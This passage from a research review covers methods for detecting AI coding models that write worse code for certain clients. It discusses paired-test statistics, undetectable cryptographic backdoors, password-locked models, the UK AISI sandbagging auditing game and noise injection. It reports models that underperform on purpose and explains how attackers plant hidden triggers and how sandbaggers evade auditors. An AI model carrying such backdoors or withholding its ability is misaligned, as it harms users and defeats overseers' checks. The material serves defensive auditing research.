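In a paired test, the tester gives the model each programming task twice, once for a neutral client and once for the client suspected of triggering worse work. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and the client's identity must be irrelevant to the task. A reviewer or scanner then scores the programs without knowing which client each one was for. If the model refuses one of the two requests, the tester drops the pair and counts the refusal separately, so that both contexts keep the same mix of tasks.

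To hide the client, the tester should remove greetings, comments and client names from the answers before scoring them. Gupta and colleagues found traces of the user's description in up to 65% of answers, including culturally specific greetings and references to the user's experience.

The tester should also leave the model's usual randomness on. As Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), a test that always takes the most likely token checks only the model's most likely answer. Suppose a program's security depends on one choice, and the suspect context raises the chance of the insecure option from 19% to 27.2%. The secure option is still more likely, so with the randomness off the model would pick it every time and the test would show no difference between contexts.

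The number of answers needed in each context depends mainly on the size of the gap:

n = [z₁ · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of vulnerable programs in the two contexts and p̄ is their average. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₂ is 0.84. With CrowdStrike's figures of 19% and 27.2%, this gives (1.168 + 0.499)² / 0.00672, or about 414 independent answers per context. (The figure of 550 programs used earlier was for a 90% chance.)

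A tester who compares 120 contexts with the neutral one needs a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by 120, which raises z₁ to 3.53. The table gives the number of answers per context to three significant figures.

| Share of vulnerable programs | One context | 120 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 19% → 27.2% | 414 | 1,010 |
| 19% → 23% | 1,630 | 3,960 |
| 19% → 21% | 6,280 | 15,300 |

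Detecting a quality gap half as large takes roughly four times as many answers per context. Testing 120 contexts instead of one multiplies the number needed per context by only about 2.4, but the total still grows quickly because the tester needs that many answers for every context.

These figures apply when the two sets of answers are unrelated. Pairing answers by task can reduce them, because some tasks tend to produce flaws whoever the client is, and those flaws cancel out. Suppose exactly one of the two programs is vulnerable in 20% of pairs, the suspect client's in 14.1% and the neutral client's in 5.9%. The gap is still 8.2 points, but about 231 pairs are enough to detect it.

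Repeating the same prompt is less useful than writing new tasks. If a model tends to make the same mistake each time it sees a prompt, five answers to that prompt give less information than one answer to each of five different prompts.

Testing without separating the contexts is impractical. If the affected clients send 0.1% of all requests, the overall share of vulnerable programs rises by 0.0082 percentage points. Detecting that increase would take about 360 million answers from the suspect model and as many from a clean one. A tester who sorted the same traffic by client would have 414 answers to affected clients after about 414,000 requests.

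### How strong is the CrowdStrike result?

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers in each context, which is consistent with the Tibetan figure, since 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. If both that figure and the 19% baseline came from 250 answers, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time if the context had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1 to 16 percentage points.

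That would be moderate evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one context, but it tested 120 besides the neutral one. Even if none of them had any effect, we would expect about two to show an increase this large by chance. The p-value threshold corrected for 120 comparisons is 0.0004, and the Tibetan result is far above it.

The correction is too harsh here because it treats all 120 contexts as equally likely to matter. People had good reason to expect that a Chinese model would behave differently when a prompt mentioned Tibet, and CrowdStrike says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. One way to account for this is to combine what someone expected beforehand with the result. The data are at most about 11 times as likely if the increase is real as if there is no effect. Someone who gave Tibet a 50% chance of mattering beforehand could raise that to at most about 91%. Someone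 who expected one of the 120 contexts to matter, and thought Tibet no more likely than the others, could only get to about 8%.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what CrowdStrike expected before it saw the results. The company published no predictions in advance, and six of the eight places and groups it tested are politically sensitive in China. Three picked at random from the eight would all be sensitive 36% of the time. However, the three it names as producing significantly worse code, Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, are among the most sensitive, which is some evidence that the pattern is not due to chance.

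CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence than the figure it highlights. The contexts it lists add up to 121 if 13 named organisations appeared alone and each of 12 other descriptions (including none) was combined with each of nine places or groups (also including none). Tibet would then appear in 12 contexts, with 3,000 answers. Comparing those with the 3,000 that named no place or group could detect an increase as small as about 3 percentage points. Such pooled figures could support CrowdStrike's claim that the effects of these three triggers were statistically significant, but it doesn't publish them. It also gives no rate for "a healthcare provider", one of the 12 descriptions.

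If CrowdStrike chose the Tibetan control system as an example because its rate was high, the true increase is probably smaller than 8.2 points. Testing the same contexts on new tasks would give a fairer estimate.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose a judge catches a share s of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. If the true share of vulnerable programs is p, the judge will report:

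measured share = f + (s − f) · p

The gap between two contexts therefore shrinks by the same factor:

measured gap = (s − f) · true gap

If the true rates of vulnerable programs are 19% and 27.2%, a judge that catches 80% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would give measured rates of 23.3% and 29.0%. The gap falls from 8.2 to 5.7 points, and the tester needs about 920 answers per context instead of 414.

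CrowdStrike's judge was probably somewhat better than this. Its accuracy on 85 answers was 91%, or eight errors, and its F1 score was 0.89, which together put s − f between about 0.79 and 0.85 on that sample. A measured gap of 8.2 points would then correspond to a true gap of about 10. The same figures imply that at least 31 of the 85 answers (36%) were vulnerable. That is well above DeepSeek-R1's baseline, so the sample may have included answers from weaker models.

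All this assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both contexts. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound programs written for Tibet and none of the others, it would produce a false gap of 8.1 points, almost exactly the size of the gap CrowdStrike found. This risk is the main reason to hide the client from the judge.

A scanner can also miss a whole category of flaw. *SecDrift* (2026) tested whether mentioning an industry changes the security of AI-written code, and its scanner flagged nothing in six categories. Human reviewers checked 90 programs from those categories and found flaws the scanner had missed in 24 of them. Those 24 included 14 of the 15 programs checked for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser. *SecDrift* notes that these categories don't affect its comparison of industries, because they contribute no flagged programs.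 But for the same reason, the comparison could not have detected a difference between industries in these categories.

### How much harmless wording matters

A clean model's code may also get slightly better or worse when the client changes, so the tester needs to know how large such changes normally are. *SecDrift*, the closest test of the hospital example, found no significant effect of industry context in either direction, and placebo wording gave no sign that some industries are safe or dangerous to mention. This helps a tester, because a clear gap for hospitals would then be unusual. One of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1, returned code for only 43% of the prompts, so the rates for that model are less reliable.

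Even explicit instructions can have a small effect. *CIPHER* (2026) gave seven models cryptography tasks in three versions, with 150 prompts in each. The share of vulnerable answers was 74.2% with neutral prompts, 76.9% with prompts that encouraged insecure code, and 71.7% with prompts that asked for secure code. CrowdStrike's 8.2-point increase from an irrelevant detail looks large next to these differences, although *CIPHER*'s high baseline left less room for an increase.

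Other changes in wording have larger effects. *The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) deleted one phrase at a time from 150 programming prompts, which gave 4,320 edited prompts, and ran these on three models in three programming languages. The table shows the share of Python programs that were vulnerable.

| Model | Original prompts | Edited prompts |
|---|---|---|
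| Qwen 2.5 | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4 | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Athene-V2 | 37.3% | 39.1% |

(The paper's text reverses this difference, but its counts match the table.) Some of the deleted phrases mattered for security, such as a condition on who may use a function, so these edits were not all harmless.

Comparing each edited prompt with its own original would also remove a possible bias from prompt length. A long prompt has more phrases to delete, so it appears more often in the edited set than in the original one. If long prompts ask for riskier programs, the edited set would look worse even if the deletions had no effect. This may partly explain the paper's finding that deleting a phrase from the sixth sentence of a Python prompt led to vulnerable code up to 100% of the time, since only long prompts have a sixth sentence.

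Collecting more answers can't eliminate harmless variation between contexts. Suppose irrelevant changes of client shift a clean model's vulnerability rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A true increase of 8.2 points would then be 2.7 standard deviations above normal, however many answers the tester collected. Among 120 harmless contexts, the chance that at least one showed an increase that large would be about 31%.

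Subtracting a clean reference model's gap between the contexts, as in the search for triggers, reduces this problem. If the clean model writes vulnerable programs 19% of the time in both contexts, the comparison requires about 770 answers per context from each model. Subtraction removes variation that both models share, such as the effect of a client description that makes the task harder to understand. It doesn't remove quirks unique to the suspect model, which may also be harmless.

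### Trying a list of candidate triggers

A paired test requires first choosing a context to test. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) presents a way to check many candidate contexts at once. It studies models whose output is slanted whenever the input mentions a chosen name, such as a summarisation model that writes positive summaries of any article that mentions a certain company. As with careless code, each answer looks normal and there is no fixed payload.

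They planted the slant by training the model against a second model that rates sentiment. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), an earlier version of the work, describes a training loss with four parts. The first two penalise poor summaries of ordinary articles and summaries that are not positive when the name is present. The other two, which have a quarter of the weight, penalise poor summaries when the name is present and positive ones when it isn't. The sentiment model takes weighted mixtures of words as input, which let the gradient through, as in CLIBE.

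With "Twitter" as the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 70%, and it stayed at 40% without the trigger. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 41.7 to 39.3. One summary read "A badass lion has escaped from South Africa's Karoo National Park". In another case, the ordinary summary gave the price in a company's sale as undisclosed, while the slanted one gave it as £1.5 billion. The slant may therefore have made some summaries less accurate as well as more positive.

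The detection method inserts each candidate name into test articles and has the model summarise each article with and without the name. A separate model turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each name, the method averages the distance between the two vectors over all the articles. It flags a name if this average is unusually large compared with those of the other candidates, using the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse but with a threshold of 2.24.

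Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on three models, each with a different kind of slant triggered by the word "Twitter". They tested 40 candidate triggers, all names of large American companies. The method identified the trigger in all three models, though "Facebook" also scored high, probably because its meaning is similar. This effect could help a tester detect a trigger related to hospitals even if their list includes only clinics.

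The threshold is rather low for 40 candidate names. If a clean model's distances followed a normal distribution, about 40% of clean models would have at least one name above the threshold. An attacker can also train the model to keep its summaries similar with and without the trigger, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that this training weakens the slant.

The method doesn't require the tester to know the slant, which is an advantage for summaries but a problem for code. The harmless changes that come with hospital software would increase the distance whether or not the program got worse. Replacing the distance with a quality score would solve this and turn the method into a series of paired tests.

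### RAVEN and unusually uniform answers

*Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAVEN, a method designed specifically for semantic backdoors. It looks for topics on which a model always gives the same answer and other models disagree. The researchers chose 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination and Tesla, and three perspectives on each. They used ten prompts for each combination of topic and perspective, 360 in total, and sent each prompt to every model six times.

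Another language model groups the six answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. RAVEN then calculates the entropy of the groups from their shares of the answers, with the same formula as CLIBE. The entropy is 0 if all six answers agree and 0.45 if one differs. Because 0.45 is already above RAVEN's threshold of 0.3, a prompt counts as suspicious only if all six answers mean the same thing. RAVEN combines this consistency with the share of other models that answer differently, and flags the highest scores.

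To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about a public figure and 100 balanced pairs on other subjects. RAVEN gave all four average suspicion scores between 86.5 and 91.7 out of 100. It flagged between 71% and 100% of the questions about that person, depending on the model.

RAVEN also flagged ordinary models on nine of the 12 topics. GPT-4o, for instance, consistently answered that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. Min and colleagues call such cases semantic backdoors, and their definition includes accidental ones. But a model can consistently give an unusual answer that nobody planted, so these results are of little use for estimating how often RAVEN raises false alarms.

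The method would probably miss carelessly written hospital software, because programs with different flaws differ in meaning and the entropy would stay high. The researchers also point out that RAVEN can find backdoors only on topics someone has listed. Its comparison with other models is more useful for assessing a quality gap, because a gap that every model shares is less likely to come from a backdoor in one of them.

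### Searching for contexts nobody listed

Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs on which a model performs badly, without being told which groups to check. *Domino* (2022) defines a slice as a group on which the model's average score is lower than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin. This is a quality gap, except that the tasks inside and outside the slice need not match. The method takes a trained classifier and labelled examples, and tries to identify the slices.

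The members of each group must also have something in common besides their errors. If 190 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, those 190 form a group with a 100% error rate, but that grouping doesn't show what else they share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) therefore describes the aim as finding groups that are both coherent and high in errors. Methods for finding these groups usually cluster the inputs or reduce them to a few dimensions, and a person then describes what each group has in common.

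The description of a discovered group can be wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model which does badly on such a group often does no worse across all examples of the concept the group seems to represent. For instance, a search might return 40 flawed programs that are all for hospitals, while the model's other hospital programs are fine. The paper's method instead starts from a hypothesis, such as that the model does badly on hospital software, and collects all the examples of that software.

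The method in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces human checking. It picks out errors that may belong together and asks a person whether they do. On several groups of toxic comments that a classifier got wrong, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

A company that runs a coding assistant could apply these methods to its own traffic. If it scored 100,000 programs and 1% were for hospitals, the 1,000 hospital programs would be about enough to detect CrowdStrike's gap when testing 120 contexts. The company should search for groups in one half of the data and measure the gap in the other, because a group chosen for its many flaws will have a high flaw rate in the half used to choose it, even if only by chance. Splitting the data would leave only 500 hospital programs for the measurement, but testing a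 few suspected groups requires a much smaller correction for multiple comparisons than testing 120.

The search could still pick out hospitals because their software is harder to write. A paired test with new tasks would show whether that was the reason. Slice discovery therefore works well for finding candidate contexts, which the paired test can then check. The theorem on poisoned subgroups described earlier would not apply to this combination, because it covers only defences without an outside measure of quality. None of these studies tested slice discovery on a planted drop in code quality.

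### Tests for any change in the outputs

A more general kind of test asks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues use one to check whether a company that hosts a model is really running the version it advertises. They measure the distance between two sets of answers as:

MMD = |average φ(P) − average φ(Q)|²

P and Q are the two distributions of answers, φ turns each answer into a list of features, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the MMD is larger than random sampling would produce, we conclude that the distributions differ.

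The choice of φ determines what the test can detect. Gao and colleagues had most success with features that record which token appears at each position. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this version had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or a hidden watermark. Using it, they found that 11 of 31 hosted versions of Llama models differed from the weights Meta released. A tester who wants to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment on a hosted model could use this test to check that the host is serving the intended model.

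The same features would be useless for comparing contexts, because programs for hospitals and programs for shops contain different words. But φ can be a single number, 1 if a program is vulnerable and 0 if not. For any one task, the MMD is then the squared difference between the two vulnerability rates, or 0.0067 for CrowdStrike's figures. No other difference affects the test, and it needs about as many answers as an ordinary comparison of two rates.

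Other tests detect a change in a hosted model more cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a service reports for the first token of an answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) minimizes randomness so that the model outputs only tokens tied for most likely. A token that appears in only one of the two sets of answers then counts as evidence of a change. A customer could use either test to detect an update and decide when to repeat the paired tests, but neither measures quality.

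Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from a score for each answer, which suits a quality gap better. Their test also lets the tester look at the results after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores differ. After each pair of answers, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

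(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The two scores are b and b′, and φ is now a small neural network that learns from earlier batches how to bet. The tester can raise the alarm when the gambler reaches 20 units, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if there is no real difference.

Richter and colleagues compare two models, but a tester could use the same method on one model in two contexts. With ε at zero, a simple bet might multiply the money by 1.23 when only the hospital program is vulnerable, by 0.77 when only the neutral one is, and by 1 otherwise. If 27.2% of hospital programs and 19% of neutral ones are vulnerable, independently within each pair, the gambler reaches 20 units after about 320 pairs on average. A network that first has to learn to bet would take longer.

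The term exp(ε) sets a tolerance by reducing the gambler's money a little with each bet, so the bets pay off only if the difference is larger than ε allows. The tester can use this to ignore small, harmless differences between contexts after measuring how large they usually are. In the researchers' own tests, hundreds of prompts were enough to detect models whose safety training had been removed, and the false positive rate with no tolerance stayed below 5%.

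### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No such test can find the cryptographic backdoors mentioned earlier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves the loan.

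The first construction relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which only checks signatures. The company adds a signature check to the model. If part of the application is a valid signature for the rest, the altered model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the same output as the original. A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature in any realistic amount of time, and so can't find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing other applicants' altered forms doesn't help the tester produce new signatures.

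An auditor who read the model's code might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees all the weights. It applies to a simple network that starts from random weights:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest developer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and reverses the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and can use the bank's own training data and method.

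Later work extends these results to more realistic models. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover any neural network whose owner scrambles it before release with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, which is still impractical. They also give a related construction for language models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant a backdoor in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by hiding a small change to the weights under random noise. They prove that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can distinguish the result from a clean classifier with the same kind of noise. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors did little better than guessing at detecting this backdoor.

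A quality gap for hospitals is still detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor must leave the model accurate on ordinary data, so the inputs that trigger it must be vanishingly rare. Kalavasis and colleagues likewise describe the changes in behaviour as having essentially zero probability in the population. A signature that only the attacker can produce is rare enough, but hospitals are a common type of client, and comparing 414 of their requests with 414 matched neutral ones would usually reveal the gap.

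An attacker can get closer to the cryptographic case by making the trigger narrower. If the trigger combines five conditions, such as the type of client, the country and the programming language, with ten options for each, there are 100,000 combinations. A tester who tried them all would need about 1,800 answers per combination, or 180 million in total. But if the options are equally common, the backdoor affects only one request in 100,000, so an attacker who wants to harm hospitals in general can't hide this way.

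An attacker who wants to harm a single company can use a trigger as rare as that company's name, which outside testers would have little chance of guessing. But the company itself has only one context to check. It can compare the code the model writes when given the company's name with the code it writes for an invented client. CrowdStrike similarly recommends that companies test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks.

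## Recovering performance that a model withholds

An auditor can change a model slightly and see whether its work improves, instead of comparing its work for different clients. If fine-tuning on a single good example raises the model's score by 30 points, the model probably had the ability already, because one example is too little to teach a new skill. A jump that large is therefore evidence that the model was underperforming. Most research on this approach concerns sandbagging. None of it tested a modest drop in code quality for certain clients, so what follows about that case is inference.

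### Password-locked models

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't:

P(y | x) = S(y | x) if x contains the password, and W(y | x) if it does not

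The model does strong work (S) when a password appears and weak work (W) otherwise. This reverses the usual backdoor, in which the trigger causes the bad behaviour. Researchers use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, then try to recover it without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell well short of their full ability.

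Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability to write code but worked less well on maths, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward. A modest quality gap shouldn't cause that problem, because if 27.2% of a model's hospital programs are vulnerable, training can still reward the other 72.8%.

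### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but a real auditor would not. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team made five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests. Each team had three or four people.

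The red team chose the tests, which covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The 8.2-point gap that CrowdStrike reported would have been too small to count. Benign models could score no more than 5 points below the original models the red team built them from. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks to confuse the auditors.

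In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct solutions from Claude Opus 4.1. Throughout the game, it could compare the suspects with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be benign. To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every benign model a probability of at most 50%. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

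The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, padded copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 95% |

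The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Giving every model a probability of 50% would have gotten three right. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules required extreme answers to win. The correct verdict on Oak in phase one was partly luck, because the team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning test, where it wasn't, and only 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, where it was.

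### Why transcripts and probes misled the auditors

Cedar's transcripts contained nothing obviously suspicious. The red team had trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to match the word probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, so its mistakes looked like a smaller model's genuine mistakes. In one example, Cedar correctly listed the musical instruments in a question but gave the total as 8 instead of 11. Llama-3.1-8B also answered incorrectly, giving 6.

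Benign models, however, often seemed to be withholding performance. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's transcripts flagged the model's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to half. The team also tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, to see whether any would produce a surprising jump in scores. Some benign models gained more from these than Cedar did.

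Transcript reading had worked better in an earlier trial game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and led to no false accusations. The sandbagger it caught was trained on answers from a model told to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously deliberate. Hospital software written a little carelessly would be more like Cedar's work than that sandbagger's.

Probes gave better evidence than transcripts. The blue team trained them on contrast pairs much like those of Bajwa and Poesio, and Cedar's deception scores were higher than the reference model's on many tests. But the double negatives that the red team had taught Baobab and Oak also set off the probes. Maple's scores were also higher than the team's baseline, a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set. The blue team had no reliable way to correct for these false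 alarms and based few of its verdicts on the probes.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In phase two, the blue team took one correct solution to a task, fine-tuned the model on it many times over, and kept the version that scored highest. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password. The team did not have time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, but the researchers did so after the game. Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although its password raised the score by only 13. The increase from fine-tuning can therefore overstate how much ability a model was withholding.

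Benign models sometimes improved too. A single demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the reference model's score on some of the reasoning questions by the same amount. At tic-tac-toe, most models came close to a perfect score, because the opponent always responded the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstration. Choosing the version with the highest score also favours lucky results, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

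Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. A developer who only wants good work can train every model on correct demonstrations without knowing which ones were sandbagging. An auditor has to identify the sandbagging models, and improvements in benign models make that harder.

The researchers caution that their tests had clear correct answers and did not include open-ended work such as research, where sandbagging may be harder to detect. Code security poses some of the same difficulty, because a program can pass every functional test and still lack an input check. The researchers also note that both sandbaggers were built from the same model, that only one blue team took part, and that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal.

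### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested a method that needs no demonstrations. They added random numbers to a model's weights and checked whether its scores improved. Noise should mostly lower an ordinary model's scores. A sandbagging model must have both the ability to answer correctly and some mechanism that suppresses it, and a little noise may disrupt the suppression before it does much damage to the ability.

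The researchers increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The average ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbaggers. Most sandbaggers were prompted to answer incorrectly, but two were password-locked and had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. In another test, Mistral Large was asked to do its best but then came across a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved about two thirds of 30 problems, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

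Later results were less consistent. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* tested a related method, adding noise to activations instead of weights, on a password-locked maths model from Greenblatt and colleagues. It reports no improvement when the model always chose the most likely token, and only a small one from the best of 100 noise patterns when the model chose tokens with its usual randomness. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried weight noise on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger reliably. By contrast, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that weight noise could detect models trained to underperform selectively, and that fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored the suppressed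 abilities.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues compared several methods of recovering withheld performance in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026). When a prompt told models to underperform, adding noise to their weights raised the average score on a general knowledge test by 9 to 29 points in three cases and lowered it by 1 point in the fourth. The noise did much worse on four Mistral models that had been trained to sandbag. The table shows the percentage of questions these models answered correctly. The "circuit-broken" models had extra training so that their activations, and not only their answers, would differ when the password was absent.

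| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning (better of two versions) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The third method supplies an opening phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer. The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, looks for attention heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads during sandbagging, and trains a few extra parameters to adjust them. Fine-tuning recovered much less performance from the password-locked models here than it did in the auditing game, so a few good demonstrations are not always enough.

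Noise seems poorly suited to finding a modest quality gap. If 72.8% of a model's hospital programs are secure and noise restores the share to the usual 81%, the improvement ratio is only 1.11, within the range Tice and colleagues found for ordinary models. Chance alone could produce a larger ratio. If an auditor scored 100 programs from each of 100 noisy versions, the highest-scoring version would have about 84% secure programs even if the noise had no effect. Tice and colleagues also warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks such as software engineering, because it may damage the model's ability as quickly as it disrupts the sandbagging.

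### When the affected context is unknown

The source of the demonstrations also mattered in the auditing game. Cedar sandbagged broadly, so training it on one science question improved its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking challenges, and demonstrations from other tests barely improved its score on them. The blue team tried two such demonstrations, saw no improvement, and wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging.

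Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations from one locked subject often restored a model's ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject they had never locked were not very effective. If a coding assistant does worse work for hospitals, training it on good programs for shops might therefore not fix the problem. But if it also does worse work for schools and charities, training it on good programs for any one of these clients might help with all three.

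An auditor still has to guess which contexts are affected, as in a paired test. An auditor who suspects hospitals also has less need for elicitation, because replacing the hospital with a neutral client works like a password. If the model can write better code, it should do so after that change.

Elicitation might be more useful for software that only a hospital would order, since a matching task for a neutral client may not exist. The auditor could fine-tune one copy of the model on a few careful hospital programs and another on a few careful programs for neutral clients, then compare how much each improves in its own context:

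excess gain = gain for hospitals − gain for neutral clients

Careful examples may improve any model's code, so the neutral gain is subtracted from the hospital gain. Suppose training reduces the share of vulnerable programs to 15% in both contexts, from 27.2% for hospitals and 19% for neutral clients. The excess gain is then 8.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an auditor would need about 710 programs in each context before training and another 710 in each afterwards, or 2,840 in total. Comparing the two contexts directly takes only 828 in total. A large excess gain could also have an innocent cause. For example, hospital software may be harder to write, which would leave more room for improvement.

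### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Removal seems easier than detection, but the evidence is mixed on whether general retraining can fix the problem without anyone finding the affected context. Safety training did not reliably remove the Sleeper Agents backdoor. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated data undid the sandbagging in simpler models that withheld security flaws when reviewing code, but worked less well on a model hardened against such training.

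A more targeted approach is to remove a known backdoor and see whether unknown ones disappear with it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Each had its own trigger of three unusual words. The payloads were:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
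- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. But the model still produced the two fixed sentences almost every time after the researchers removed other types of backdoor. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when both required similar changes to the model's activations.

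The same amount of training on text without triggers, about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors intact, which is discouraging for a developer who hopes ordinary further training will be enough. The spread from one backdoor to another is more encouraging, but every trigger was a fixed phrase, and no payload lowered the quality of the model's work, the closest being negative text.

Iwahana and colleagues turned a similar idea into a defence. They planted a "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained the model to respond properly to that trigger. Each step used 200 examples. This substantially reduced the success rate of unknown backdoors in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models while preserving their general usefulness. It worked on triggers based on style and sentence structure as well as fixed wording. But in the main tests the payload was again compliance with harmful requests, and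 the defender had to know the payload in advance.

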